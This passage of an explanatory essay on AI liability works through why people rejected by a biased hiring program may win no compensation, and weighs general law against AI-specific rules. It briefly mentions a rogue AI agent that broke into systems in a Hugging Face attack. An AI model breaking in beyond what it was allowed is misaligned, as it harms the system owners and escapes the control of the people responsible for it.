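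A rejected applicant may still get no compensation. Suppose the program treats real applicants as it did those in the trial, and about 40 of the 840 women it rejects lose their chance because of bias. Each woman has about a 5% chance of being among the 40, but civil courts usually require a claimant to show a probability above 50% that bias caused her loss. All 840 could therefore lose their cases even if everyone agreed that 40 women had been harmed. If each lost chance was worth €10,000, a court could instead divide €400,000 among all 840, or about €476 each, but many legal systems wouldn't allow that. In some countries, discrimination law helps by requiring the employer to disprove bias once there is statistical evidence of it.

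An impact assessment might have prevented the harm, but it doesn't compensate the women, and any fine goes to the government. The GDPR lets people claim compensation when a violation causes them damage, but they must prove both the violation and the damage.

### The case for relying on general law

Ordinary law on negligence, products, discrimination and consumer protection already covers AI companies, without legislators first having to define AI or predict its uses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on older laws, which gives this approach some support.

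But experts cited in the same article say that US law may not cover rogue agents, and Congress is drafting bills. The main federal anti-hacking law would probably be difficult to apply because it concerns intentional access, and OpenAI's staff may not have intended any. Kaminski also argues that US tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, misses many AI harms because they are small, cumulative, hard to trace or not physical.

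These gaps are a reason to change general law as well as to write special AI law. A legislature could make the owner of an AI agent responsible for its break-ins, or let courts award damages to a group whose individual losses are uncertain. It could do either without requiring risk assessments. Even then, damages would be inadequate after a disaster that cost more than the developer was worth or killed the people who would have sued.

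Lawsuits are also slow to produce clear rules. Garcia's case took almost two years and ended without resolving whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, so the next family to sue will probably have to argue the point again.
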